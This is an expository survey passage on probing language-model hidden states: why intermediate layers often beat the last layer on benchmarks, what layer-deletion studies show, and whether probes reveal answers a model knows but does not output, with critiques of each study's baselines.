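In the three-layer example, a linear probe does best on layer 2, because layer 2 computes the answer and layer 3 discards most of it. Probe accuracy in large networks often peaks before the last layer too, but that alone doesn't show that their last layers discard information. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) measured how common this pattern is in language models. They used the hidden states of every layer as embeddings (vectors that represent whole texts) and scored them on 32 English tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB). The models included Pythia and Llama 3, which are transformers that predict the next token; BERT, which fills in masked words; and Mamba, which replaces attention with a running summary that it updates at each token. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last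 one. The best layer was often near mid-depth, and the average gain ranged from 2 to 16 percentage points. Choosing the best of a dozen or more layers after seeing the scores exaggerates the gain a little, but this is too small an effect to explain a gain of 16 points.

A text has one hidden state per token, so an embedding of the whole text has to reduce them to one vector. Skean and colleagues do not state how they did this for the tasks, although they averaged the states over tokens for one of their other measures. The choice could affect how much performance falls in the late layers. In a next-token predictor, only the last position has access to the whole text, but its last-layer state also has to produce the next token. An average depends less on that one state, but it includes states from positions that had access only to the start of the text. The data processing inequality does not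 apply to a single position or to an average, so a real gain in information towards the middle layers is possible.

Most of these tasks also use a weaker method than a linear probe to read the embeddings. MTEB trains a classifier on the embeddings for only 10 of the 32 tasks. The other 22 involve clustering, reranking or judging how similar two texts are. They depend on distances or angles between embeddings, without using labels to learn which directions matter. Suppose a hidden state has one coordinate for the meaning of a text and one for its likely next word. In a middle layer, two texts with the same meaning but different next words have the states $(1, 0.5)$ and $(1, -0.5)$, and a text with the opposite meaning has $(-1, 0.5)$. The two that share a meaning are 1 apart, while the two that share a next word are 2 apart. If the later layers multiply the second coordinate by ten, the texts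 that share a meaning end up 10 apart, and the texts that share a next word are still 2 apart. Clustering now groups the texts by next word, although a linear probe can still read the meaning perfectly from the first coordinate. Scores on these tasks can therefore fall in the late layers even when no information is lost and a linear probe works as well as before.

### Matrix-based entropy

Skean and colleagues suggest that middle layers do well because they keep enough information while discarding low-level noise. They support this with a measure called matrix-based entropy. Let the rows of a matrix $\mathbf Z$ be hidden states, and let $\mathbf K = \mathbf Z\mathbf Z^\top$ be the table of dot products between them. If $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $\mathbf K$ and $\mathrm{tr}(\mathbf K)$ is their sum, the entropy of order $\alpha$ is

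$$S_\alpha(\mathbf Z)=\frac{1}{1-\alpha}\log\sum_i\left(\frac{\lambda_i}{\mathrm{tr}(\mathbf K)}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

Each fraction inside the brackets is the share of the states' total squared length that lies along one direction, so the fractions add up to 1. Skean and colleagues mostly set $\alpha$ to 1, where the formula becomes the Shannon entropy of these shares. The entropy is high when the states spread evenly over many directions and low when a few directions dominate.

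Suppose two inputs have the hidden states $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. Both eigenvalues are 1, so each is half of the total, and the entropy is 1 bit. If a layer multiplies the first coordinate by 3, the states become $(3,0)$ and $(0,1)$, the eigenvalues become 9 and 1, and the entropy falls to 0.47 bits. The multiplication is reversible, so it does not change the Shannon information the states carry about the input or any label.

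Matrix-based entropy measures how widely hidden states spread, without using labels. Skean and colleagues prove that the Shannon information between the input and the hidden state is at most an entropy $H(Z)$, which they interpret as matrix-based entropy. That interpretation fails in the stretched example if the two inputs are equally likely, because the hidden state has 1 bit of information about the input but its matrix-based entropy is only 0.47 bits.

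When Skean and colleagues computed this entropy over the tokens of single prompts, it dipped sharply in the middle layers of Pythia, where the model's task performance tends to peak. If the entropy tracked information about the tasks, the best layers would have had the least. It also rose in the early layers when they replaced words with random tokens, which made the prompts more varied but less meaningful. They traced the dip to the points where a block adds its output to the hidden state. The outputs themselves had only mildly reduced entropy. Adding a large vector along one direction would lower the entropy in this way without erasing anything.

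Entropy and related measures correlate strongly with task performance across Pythia's layers. But any two curves that bend near the middle of a network will correlate across its layers, whether or not one causes the other. BERT's entropy stays high at every depth and Mamba's is fairly flat, yet intermediate layers have the same advantage in both models. The advantage therefore does not require a dip in entropy, and these measurements do not show that middle layers hold more information in total.

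### Image models

For images, the late fall is the exception. Skean and colleagues probed every layer of five vision transformers on ImageNet-1k, a set of labelled photographs:

| Model | What it learns from | Where accuracy peaks |
|---|---|---|
| ViT | Labelled images | Final layers |
| BEiT | Predicting masked parts of an image | Final layers |
| MAE | Reconstructing masked parts of an image | Final layers |
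| DINOv2 | Altered copies of the same image | Final layers |
| AIM | Predicting the next part of an image | Middle layers |

AIM, the only one of the five that predicts a sequence step by step as GPT does, also has a dip in entropy at mid-depth. Skean and colleagues conclude that middle layers do best because of this kind of training, called autoregressive training. The evidence is thin, because it comes from a single autoregressive image model that may differ from the others in more than its training objective. BERT is also evidence against this conclusion, since its middle layers do best even though it isn't autoregressive and learns by filling in masked words, much as BEiT fills in masked patches. Autoregressive training may explain the dip in entropy better than it explains the peak in performance.

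A broader version of the idea is that the last layers serve the task the network was trained on. ViT was trained to label images, which is also the probe's task, so it is unsurprising that the probe's accuracy rises through to the last layer. When the two tasks differ, the last layers may be less useful to the probe. Skean and colleagues cite Bordes and colleagues (2023), who found that discarding certain layers from self-supervised vision encoders can improve accuracy on later tasks.

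### A stronger reader at the last layer

A probe's score might fall in the last layers because they lose information about the property being probed, or because they store that information in a form that a linear probe cannot read. Either can happen when training specialises these layers in predicting the next token.

Language models are unlikely to lose information outright by the last layer. Under the injectivity theorem, the last-token state keeps all the prompt's information at every layer, at least in exact arithmetic. The closest states that Nikolaou and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B also didn't get closer together in the final layers. The theorem doesn't cover averages over tokens, speech models or image models, so information loss could still explain the last layer's weaker performance in those cases.

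To separate loss from a change of format, a researcher can train a stronger reader on the last layer. In the three-layer example, a linear probe extracts the full bit from layer 2, which holds $(A, B, A \text{ XOR } B)$. Compare two possible last layers after it:

| Last layer | Linear probe | Probe with a hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| $A$ AND $B$ | 0.31 bits | 0.31 bits |
| $(A, B)$ | 0 bits | 1 bit |

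The linear probe's score falls in both networks, and it falls further in the one that has lost no information. Only the stronger probe shows which network has lost information.

Only a probe's success is conclusive about whether a layer contains the information, because a probe can fail when it is too small or has too few training examples. The researcher also needs to train the same kind of probe on the middle layer. Otherwise, the last layer might score higher only because its probe is stronger. Success also means more when the probe is only slightly stronger than a linear one, because it can't do much of the computation itself.

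### Words and phonemes in a speech model

In 2023, Choi and colleagues made a similar comparison on the smallest version of XLS-R, a speech model with 24 layers and 300 million parameters. They cut recordings in six languages into short clips and trained classifiers to identify which of 76 words, or which of 99 phonemes, each clip contained. On words, the linear probe showed the mid-depth peak described earlier. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units gave higher estimates of the mutual information, and retraining the upper layers of XLS-R itself gave the highest. Choi and colleagues concluded that the later layers retain the information in a nonlinear form that the linear probe misses.

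However, the retrained reader can't establish this for the last layer, because the reader shrinks with depth. When it starts from an early layer, it contains most of the network. At the last layer it is only a linear probe, and its estimate drops steeply there. The drop could mean that the information is disappearing or only that the reader is getting weaker. The probe with 1,000 hidden units is a fairer test because its size is the same at every layer. Choi and colleagues ran it at five depths, including the last layer. Its advantage over the linear probe suggests that the information's format explains some of the late drop, but doesn't show how much.

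The peak also depended on the labels. There was no peak for phonemes, and the peak for words faded as Choi and colleagues raised the minimum number of examples per word, which removed the rarer words. They attribute this to the difficulty of the task. The number of classes can't be the whole reason, since there were more phonemes than words. But they required at least 1,000 examples of each phoneme and only 200 of each word, so part of the peak may come from the probe having too little data per class. In contrast, the share of the label's entropy that the retrained reader recovered stayed about the same as the word list changed.

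### Separation between classes

Researchers often call the layer with the best linear probe "good" without defining the term. Choi and colleagues proposed a definition based on the margin, the gap that a linear function leaves between two classes. If two labels are equally common, and a function $f(z)=w\cdot z+b$ is above 0 for every hidden state with one label and below $-d$ for every state with the other, then by their theorem the error in the linear probe's estimate of the mutual information is less than $e^{-d}$ nats (1 bit is about 0.69 nats).

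The bound is easy to check for a probe that minimises log loss. If the probe gives the two labels the scores $f(z)$ and $-f(z)-d$, the right label's score is always higher than the wrong one's by more than $d$, so the loss is below $\ln(1+e^{-d})$, which is less than $e^{-d}$. Since the classes are perfectly separable, the true information is the full bit, and the estimate's error equals the loss.

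But the theorem does not limit the size of the weights. If the margin $d$ is 0.02, the bound is 0.98 nats, which is useless because the label has only 0.69 nats of entropy. Multiplying $w$ and $b$ by 500 raises the margin to 10 and lowers the bound to 0.00005 nats without changing the hidden states. Scaling the weights works this way for any separable classes, however narrow the gap. The theorem therefore shows that a linear probe can extract all the information about the label from any layer that separates the classes, but it is not a reason to prefer a layer with a wider gap.

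One could repair the definition by fixing the length of $w$, so that $d$ is a real distance between the classes. A layer could still increase that distance by making all its hidden states longer, so the definition would also have to fix the scale of the states. In practice, training restricts a probe's weights. Choi and colleagues, for example, stopped training early, and a probe whose weights have little time to grow may well do better where the classes are farther apart.

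### Deleting layers

If some layers lose information about the answer, deleting them might make a model more accurate. *TELL-TALE* (Naim, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) found that it can. Their method, TALE, deletes a layer by leaving out what it adds to the hidden state. TALE tries deleting each layer in turn, keeps the deletion that gives the highest accuracy on a validation set, and repeats without retraining the model. They got the idea from reading intermediate layers with the logit lens, which for many tasks gave more accurate answers than the last layer did, so the middle-layer advantage isn't confined to trained probes.

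TALE's largest gains across five models and nine benchmarks were in mathematics. Llama 3.1 8B's score on a set of difficult school problems rose from 39% to 59% after TALE deleted only layer 3 of 32, so harmful layers are not always near the end. On easy science questions, TALE deleted layers 19, 20, 21, 29 and 32, which raised the score by 1.4 points.

To explain the gains, Naim and colleagues estimated the mutual information between each layer's hidden states and the correct answer. The estimate dropped sharply at many layers, and deleting the layers TALE chose raised the estimate at the next layer. They suggested that some layers act as bottlenecks. But TALE deleted only some of the layers where the estimate dropped, and deleting every layer with a drop made the model perform very badly.

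In *TAPIOCA*, Sharma, Naim and colleagues (2026) later rejected the explanation because TALE had also deleted layers that raised the estimate. There was already a theoretical reason to doubt it, since the true information across all positions can never recover after a drop, but the estimates rose as well as fell. The estimates probably measured how easily a trained estimator could read the answer.

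*TAPIOCA* links the gains to unfamiliar inputs instead. Sharma and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer to infer a function $ax+b$ from examples in the prompt, with $a$ and $b$ between −1 and 1. On new functions from that range, deleting any layer with TALE reduced accuracy. On functions with $a$ and $b$ between −2 and 2, deleting layer 11 reduced the mean squared error from 0.041 to 0.034. The same deletion raised the error on the original range from 0.000008 to 0.012.

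The researchers found the same contrast in larger models. A version of Llama 3.1 8B that they had fine-tuned on mathematics scored 87.5% on a similar mathematics test, and deleting layers did not improve that score. On questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark, deleting layers raised the model's score from 36.7% to 44.1%. For ordinary models, nobody outside the developer can check which inputs resemble the training data, so it is hard to tell whether all of TALE's earlier gains have the same cause.

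Sharma and colleagues explain the gains by the distances between hidden states. On unfamiliar inputs, these distances differ from their values on familiar inputs, and the layers chosen for deletion widen the difference when they are left in. In the regression model, deleting them reduced distances that were too large. When the model was trained on coefficients between 1 and 2 and tested on coefficients between −1 and 1, deletion increased the distances, which again moved them closer to their values on familiar inputs. This counts against the simpler idea that deletion helps by making hidden states smaller.

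Their causal test is less convincing. In the fine-tuned Llama model, deleting layer 23 raised accuracy on high-school mathematics questions from 36.0% to 37.8%. Keeping the layer but adding a matrix that approximately undoes it gave 37.5%. Undoing a layer is nearly the same as deleting it, so we would expect similar scores whatever the reason deletion helps. Both gains are also under two points.

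Deleting layers also changes the input of every later layer, whereas probing a middle layer leaves the network unchanged. These studies therefore explain how a network can perform better with fewer layers, but only indirectly explain why a probe does better on a middle layer than on the last one.

### Specialisation to the next token

The most direct evidence for specialisation comes from varying what the model has to output next while keeping the fact the same. In *The Representation and Recall of Interwoven Structured Knowledge in LLMs*, Lei and Cooper (2025) gave Llama models two kinds of prompt about chemical elements. The next token is the fact itself after a prompt such as "The group of Mg is", but it is usually a word like "The" after "What is the group of Mg?" They used linear probes to predict the element's group (its column in the periodic table) from the hidden state at the last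 token.

In the later layers, the probe did much worse on the questions than on the unfinished sentences. This gap widened with depth and was larger in smaller models. In a second comparison, Lei and Cooper trained a probe to predict an element's group from prompts that asked only for its atomic number. This probe did as well as one trained on prompts about the group up to the middle layers, but fell well behind after that. So the group remained easy to read in the last layers mainly when the model was about to state it.

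A linear probe could extract less information about the element's group from the late layers, but injectivity implies that the Shannon information didn't fall, since the prompt names the element. Lei and Cooper describe the model as discarding the fact, but they didn't try a stronger probe on those layers, so the model may only have changed how it represents the fact.

Specialisation may also explain why some properties, such as the number of tokens Qwen3-4B has left to write, do not become harder to read in the late layers. This information might stay readable because how close a response is to its end affects which token should come next. By contrast, the part-of-speech information that Hewitt and colleagues saw fade in RoBERTa was mostly what the word itself already supplied. Once a model has used a word to work out what follows, keeping that word easy to read may be of little further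 use.

*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) studied what the later layers do by skipping each layer in turn, replacing its output with its input, and measuring how much the contributions of the layers above it and the final prediction changed. The experiments mainly used Llama 3.1 70B, usually on ten school mathematics problems. Skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on what the layers above it computed, but changed the prediction about as much as skipping an earlier layer did.

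They then skipped layers only at earlier positions and measured the effect on later ones. Skipping layers in the first half changed the computations at later positions considerably, while skipping layers in the second half barely changed them, apart from a few layers at the very top. So the second half seems to mainly help predict the next token, and to compute little that later positions need. The logit lens supports this, because its predictions start to approach the model's final prediction at about the depth where skipping a layer stops having much effect on later positions.

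Csordás and colleagues also compared the direction of each layer's addition with that of the hidden state it was added to. An addition that points the opposite way cancels part of the state, and one that points the same way strengthens it. Cancelling was most common in the first half of the network, while additions in the second half mostly strengthened the state. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that late layers lower probe scores by erasing information. It fits better with the earlier example, in which late layers amplify what matters for the next token until it dominates the distances between states. The measure is crude, though, because it compares the addition with the whole hidden state. If a layer erased one small property while strengthening the rest, the measure would hardly change.

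## Whether hidden states hold answers that the output does not show

If late layers amplify whatever matters for the next token, a fact could be easy to extract from a language model's middle layers but never reach its output. Several groups have reported something like this for factual questions, where a probe on the hidden states picks the right answer and the model gives a wrong one. Whether the hidden states held an answer that the output did not show depends on whether the right answer could also be picked without them. A classifier trained on the model's output might do as well as the probe, and so might one given only the text of the answer or the hidden states of a different model.

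### Probes for true and false statements

Burns and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, searched without labels for a direction in the hidden states that gives opposite truth values to the "yes" and "no" answers to a question. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, trained a small neural network on labeled hidden states to tell true statements from false ones. Orgad and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, probed models' own answers and found that information about whether an answer was correct was concentrated at particular tokens. They also used a probe to choose among 30 sampled answers, and reported that a model may encode the right answer even when it generates a wrong one.

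*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David et al., 2025) argues that such results only hint at hidden answers. A probe that sorts single statements into true and false may be detecting the model's uncertainty, and a model can recognise that an answer is wrong without knowing the right one. If researchers invent the false statements, the model will also assign most of them a low probability, so the probe can score well by detecting improbable text.

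### Knowledge as a ranking of answers

Gekhman and colleagues define knowledge through rankings. Let $S(q,a)$ be any score that uses the model to rate answer $a$ to question $q$. Let $A$ be the set of correct answers, including paraphrases, and $W$ a set of plausible wrong ones. The model's knowledge, relative to that score, is the share of correct–incorrect pairs in which the correct answer scores higher:

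$$K_q(S)=\frac{1}{|A|\,|W|}\sum_{a\in A}\sum_{w\in W}\mathbf 1\left[S(q,a)>S(q,w)\right].$$

This is the AUC within a single question, except that a tie counts as a failure rather than half a success. Because all the answers belong to the same question, a score that reflects only how easy the question is or how famous its subject is can't do well.

Gekhman and colleagues tested three external scores, which use only the model's output probabilities. The first is $P(a\mid q)$, the probability that the model generates the answer, and the second adjusts this for the answer's length. The third, P(True), is the probability the model assigns to the option "correct" when asked whether a proposed answer is correct. Their internal score is the output of a linear probe on the hidden states. By their definition, hidden knowledge exists if an internal score has a higher average $K$ than every external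 score, by a statistically significant margin.

One of the questions for Gemma 2 9B was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. BMW, however, makes an engine called the B58.

| Answer | Correct | $P(a\mid q)$ | Length-adjusted | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | ≈ 0 | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.110 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.114 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
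| BMW engines | no | ≈ 0 | 0.036 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.873 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | ≈ 0 | 0.041 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| **Pairs ranked correctly** | | 3 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four wrong ones gives eight pairs. $P(a\mid q)$ ranks "Volvo" above every wrong answer except "BMW", but ranks "Volvo Buses" above none of them, so $K$ is 3/8. The probe ranks all eight pairs correctly, but it gives every answer a probability below 50%, so it would have rejected all six if used as a true-or-false classifier.

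### Results for three models

Gekhman and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B on about 1,700 questions each. The questions asked whom someone is married to, who wrote a book, which company makes a product, or which label represents a musician. Each question has a single answer that is hard to guess. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers from the model and also included the answer it gives when it always picks the most likely token. Qwen2.5 14B then compared each answer with the reference answer. For 64% of questions, the reference answer was not among the samples, so the researchers added it by hand.

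They trained the probe on 2,000 other questions, with one correct and one wrong answer to each, and chose the layer where it did best on a separate development set. They used only questions the model had answered correctly. Otherwise the wrong answers would have come mostly from questions the model couldn't answer, and the probe might have learned to recognise those questions instead of comparing answers.

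The probe had a higher $K$ than any external score for all three models and all four kinds of question, by 40% on average. This gap is relative, so if the best external score ranked 50% of the pairs correctly, a 40% gap would mean that the probe ranked 70% correctly. The average gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. P(True) was always the best external score, so models could often verify answers that they were unlikely to generate. Looking only at the generated answers would therefore have overestimated how much was hidden.

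For 56% of questions, none of the 1,000 sampled answers was correct. Yet for 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong answer even though the model had never produced it. The share was still 7.2% when counting only cases where the model also gave the reference answer a probability below 1%.

Using the probe to choose among the sampled answers raised average accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%, a relative gain of 12%. Choosing the most probable sampled answer gave 22.3%. With the reference answers added to the samples, the probe's choices were right 32.0% of the time, but a model can't use that improvement without first generating those answers.

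Gemma had the largest gap in $K$ but gained only 4% from this reranking, while Llama had the smallest gap and gained 15%. The two measures can differ because $K$ counts every pair, while reranking depends only on which sampled answer comes first. The 40% figure is therefore a poor guide to how much better a model could answer. Gekhman and colleagues also don't report reranking by P(True), their best external score, so some of the 12% gain may have been possible using the output alone.

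### Trained and untrained readers

Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on 4,000 labelled answers, but the external scores used no labels. The gap between them therefore combines the benefits of access to the hidden states and of training on labels. Separating the two would require training a second model on the outputs with the same labels, which Gekhman and colleagues did not do.

As other controls, they removed training questions that overlapped with the test facts, used plausible wrong answers sampled from the model, and found that half as much training data gave nearly the same result. The comparison with $P(a\mid q)$ also rules out that the probe merely picks the most probable answer. But none of these controls gives the output scores the help that the probe had.

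In the Volvo example, subtracting $P(a\mid q)$ from P(True) ranks the answers better than any of the three separate scores. The difference is 0.980 for "Volvo Buses", 0.979 for "BMW Group", 0.914 for "Volvo", and at most 0.245 for the rest. This ranks seven of the eight pairs correctly, compared with five for P(True) alone. Such a formula is easy to find after seeing the answers and may fail on every other question, but it shows that combining outputs can give a better ranking than the best single score. To improve on P(True), a trained reader would have to combine scores in a similar way, because rescaling P(True) alone doesn't change the order of the answers, and so doesn't change $K$.

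No experiment can satisfy the literal definition of hidden knowledge, because it compares the internal score with all possible external scores, including trained ones. A model has far more logits than numbers in its final hidden state, so the full set of next-token probabilities is generally enough to solve for that state and reproduce any probe on it. By the injectivity theorem, an ideal reader with the model's weights could then recompute every middle layer. The claim that a model has hidden knowledge is therefore meaningful only for readers with limited abilities. A fair test would train equally simple probes on the outputs and on the hidden states, using the same labels.

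The same imbalance affects multiple-choice tests. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) reports that linear probes trained on the correct options were consistently more accurate than the models' own answers. A second set of probes, trained to predict which option the model would choose, was often right more than 90% of the time. The hidden states therefore contain both the model's choice and a separate signal about the correct option. But the probes for the correct option were trained on labelled examples, while the models answered without such training, so the difference in accuracy doesn't measure how much the models fail to express.

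The probe in *Inside-Out* may also have relied on the text of the answers. Its correct training examples matched the reference answers exactly, while the wrong ones were sampled at a high temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common and can produce odd strings. A probe could learn from this that correct answers look like tidy names. The reference answers that Gekhman and colleagues added by hand are tidy names too, which might inflate the 9% figure. This can hardly be the whole explanation, since many of the wrong candidates were also ordinary names, such as "BMW". A classifier trained only on the answer's text would show how much it explains. Such a check can matter, because *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), which locates most supposed hidden knowledge in the answer margin, reports that ten surface features of the answer matched or beat probes on new data.

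### Another model's hidden states

Some questions are hard for every model, and a probe can predict failure on them without detecting anything specific to the model answering. To test this, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, gave three sets of factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems to Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. They recorded the hidden states at the last token of each question, before the model answered. They then trained linear probes to predict whether one of the models, the target, would answer correctly. One probe used the target's own hidden states, and the others used those of another language model or of an embedding model.

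On the full test sets, probes on the target model's own hidden states had no reliable advantage over probes on another model's. The two did about equally well for two of the three target models on factual questions, and for all three in mathematics. Ashuach and colleagues suspected that the models agreed too often for an advantage to show. Any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems, so a sign that one would succeed usually applied to the other too.

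They therefore kept the same probes but tested them only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. The target's own hidden states now did better on factual questions in all nine combinations of model and dataset, but still had no advantage in mathematics. Ashuach and colleagues report that, on factual questions, the target's own states closed about 5% of the gap between the best other probe's AUC and a perfect 1.

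The differences in AUC are small. After Ashuach and colleagues added a 32-billion-parameter model as another source of hidden states, the advantage for the three original models, averaged over layers, ranged from 0.015 to 0.034. The largest was Gemma's on a set of trivia questions, where 0.034 was 6.8% of the gap between the best other probe's AUC and a perfect score of 1. This implies that the best other probe had an AUC of about 0.50, which is no better than guessing, and that the probe on Gemma's own states had an AUC of about 0.53. At the best layer, the advantages were larger, between 0.030 and 0.081.

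Testing only on disagreements also puts the other model's probe at a disadvantage. If the two models agree on 80% of questions, and the other model's hidden states contain perfect information about whether that model will succeed and nothing else, a probe on those states predicts the target's success with 80% accuracy overall but is wrong on every disagreement. A probe on the target's own states might also be 80% accurate overall, but with its errors spread evenly, so it would be right on 80% of the disagreements. The two probes are equally useful in practice, and their accuracy differs only on the restricted test. So the result is good evidence that part of the signal is specific to the model, but it doesn't show that a user would gain much from access to the model's own hidden states.

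The advantage was close to zero in the early layers and became reliable from about layer 10 to 15. Ashuach and colleagues connect this with the retrieval of facts from the model's weights. That retrieval would differ between models, whereas the difficulty of a mathematics problem depends on its structure. When they replaced each factual question with a list of the names and nouns in it, the probes kept 54% to 75% of their advantage over guessing. The probes therefore probably detect largely whether the model is familiar with the things the question mentions.

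*Masked by Consensus* doesn't test *Inside-Out* directly, because its probes predict from the question alone whether a model will answer correctly, while those in *Inside-Out* compare possible answers to the same question. A similar experiment could train a probe on Llama's hidden states to rank the answers that Gemma generated. If it ranked them as well as a probe trained on Gemma's own states, the ranking would be evidence of information that such models share, though Gemma's output might still not show it.

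### Recall without truth

A model can be familiar with a subject and still answer incorrectly. For example, a model that has learned about Barack Obama's strong links with Chicago might complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" instead of "Honolulu". *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that the hidden states behind such an error look much like those behind a correct answer, because the model uses what it learned about Obama in both cases.

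To test this, they gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B 12,293 unfinished factual sentences and divided the wrong answers into two groups. They blocked attention to the words naming the subject and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. If the probabilities changed more than for the average correct answer, the error counted as associated, meaning the model had relied on what it had learned about the subject. The remaining errors counted as unassociated. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

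Cheang and colleagues then trained classifiers to separate the correct answers from each group of errors. For Llama, the AUCs were:

| Evidence | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Hidden states at the subject | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

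Popularity here is the number of views of the subject's Wikipedia page. Although this number uses no information from the model, it detected unassociated errors nearly as well as the hidden states did. Among the least popular subjects, 94% of answers were unassociated errors, compared with 34% among the most popular. A probe tested on a mixture of errors can therefore score well mainly by detecting obscure subjects.

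Refusal training had similar results. After Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to refuse questions that led to unassociated errors, it refused 82% of new questions of that kind. It refused only 28% of questions that led to associated errors, about the same as its 29.5% refusal rate for questions it would have answered correctly. Training it on associated errors instead raised its refusal rate for those questions to only 33%.

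The two groups are not a neutral sample of errors, because Cheang and colleagues chose the associated errors as cases where the model relied on the subject as heavily as it does for correct answers. The hidden states for these errors were therefore bound to somewhat resemble those for correct answers. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this for the attention measurements. As a further check, they disturbed the hidden states at the subject and at the last token, and found that associated errors depended on these states much as correct answers did.

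An AUC of 0.69 is also well above both guessing and the 0.49 from the answer's probability, so the hidden states held some information about truth that this output score missed. The last-token probe read only the last layer, where linear probes often do worse than in middle layers, so a better probe might find more. The experiment supports the claim that these signals mainly reflect recall, but it doesn't show that the hidden states contain no information about truth.

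This is less of a problem for *Inside-Out* than for the earlier truth probes, because Obama is equally familiar whether the proposed birthplace is Chicago or Honolulu, so familiarity with him can't rank the two answers. A probe might still respond to how strongly the subject is linked to each answer, and it would then score Chicago higher if Obama is more strongly linked to Chicago. Cheang and colleagues did not compare different answers to the same question, so their results don't rule this out.

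### What hidden states add to the output

When researchers do compare a probe with the output, they often choose a weak baseline. David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, probed the hidden states of Qwen3-8B after the first four tokens of its reasoning about a mathematics problem. The probe predicted whether the model would solve the problem with an AUC of 0.84. The best baseline, which combined the length of the text so far with the uncertainty about the next token, reached only 0.59. But half the problems were easy and half were hard, and the model solved 85.1% of the easy ones and 32.1% of the hard ones. At those rates, a predictor based only on which half a problem came from would have an AUC of 0.77. Most of the probe's lead over the baseline may therefore come from recognising hard problems, although the probe also did better than chance within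 each half.

A similar weakness appears in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a study of a model that applies the same layers repeatedly. On 680 logic problems, hidden states improved the prediction of correct answers by 0.111 over a baseline of features such as answer length and token probabilities. The improvement was still 0.106 when the baseline also included the required proof depth and prompt length. But on the 599 problems that the study classes as fresh, the improvement was only 0.032, and its confidence interval included zero.

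Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, built a much stronger baseline. They trained five classifiers to predict whether a response was wrong, using the following evidence:

- the identity of the answer
- surface features such as its length
- its text
- token probabilities and the agreement between repeated samples
- the text of the prompt

A final classifier combined the five scores. It was then trained again with a sixth score added, from a classifier on the hidden states about 70% of the way through the network. The increase in AUC measures how much the hidden states add to the first five scores.

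The experiments used Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on two cybersecurity tasks. In one, the model had to recall the catalogue number of an attack technique or a software weakness, and a response counted as wrong if it contained a number that doesn't exist. The other was a multiple-choice test. In the multiple-choice rows below, the baseline includes the full response.

| Model and task | Output baseline | Hidden states alone | Both | Gain |
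|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, catalogue numbers | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
| Llama, catalogue numbers | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 0.822 | 0.829 | 0.850 | 0.028 |
| Llama, multiple choice | 0.769 | 0.792 | 0.808 | 0.039 |

All four gains were statistically significant, but they are much smaller than the scores of the hidden states alone would suggest. There was little room for improvement on catalogue numbers. For Qwen, a classifier given only the number already reached an AUC of 0.983, because the same invented numbers kept recurring and it could learn to recognise them. As a share of the remaining gap to a perfect score, the gains on the two tasks are similar, at 14% to 17%. Reading Qwen's hidden states from separate statements about whether each number exists instead raised its gain on catalogue numbers to 0.004.

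The choice of baseline mattered more than the choice of model. Without token probabilities and repeated samples, Qwen's baseline on the multiple-choice test fell to 0.568, and the apparent contribution of the hidden states rose to 0.257, about nine times its value with those signals included.

Of these studies, the multiple-choice experiments come closest to supplying the control missing from *Inside-Out*, because Li and colleagues trained classifiers on the hidden states and on the outputs using the same labels. The classifier that used only hidden states did barely better for Qwen, by 0.007, and led by 0.023 for Llama. The output classifier could have been stronger, since it used a few summaries of the token probabilities rather than the full set. Both classifiers also compared responses to different questions, so part of what they detected was which questions were hard. The *Inside-Out*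 gap concerns answers to the same question, where difficulty can't help either classifier, and none of these studies measured how much of that gap would remain if a classifier were trained on the outputs.

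## Where the answer is lost between hidden state and output, and how it can be recovered

When a probe picks the right answer but the model outputs a wrong one, the right answer was lost somewhere between the probed layer and the output. It may have become hard to read in a late layer, or it may have reached the logits and been lost only when the model picked a token. Anyone who can see the logits can correct a mistake in that last step, sometimes with a single number, but an earlier loss may require changing the hidden states.

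### From the final hidden state to the emitted token

Let $z$ be the final hidden state at the last position, after the normalisation that precedes the output map. Let $U$ be the output map, with one row for each token, so that the logits are $s = Uz$. Suppose $U$ has full column rank, which means that no column is a weighted sum of the others. One can then solve for the hidden state:

$$z=(U^\top U)^{-1}U^\top s.$$

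The full logits therefore carry exactly as much Shannon information about any label as the final hidden state does. They also carry as much information that linear probes can use, because a linear probe on the state computes $Wz+b$, and replacing $z$ with the expression above turns this into a linear function of $s$. Given enough training data, a linear probe on the full logits can match any linear probe on the final state. So if the final state holds an answer that the model doesn't give, the answer is lost after the full logits are computed. If the answer is readable in a middle layer but not in the final state, it is lost in the layers between them.

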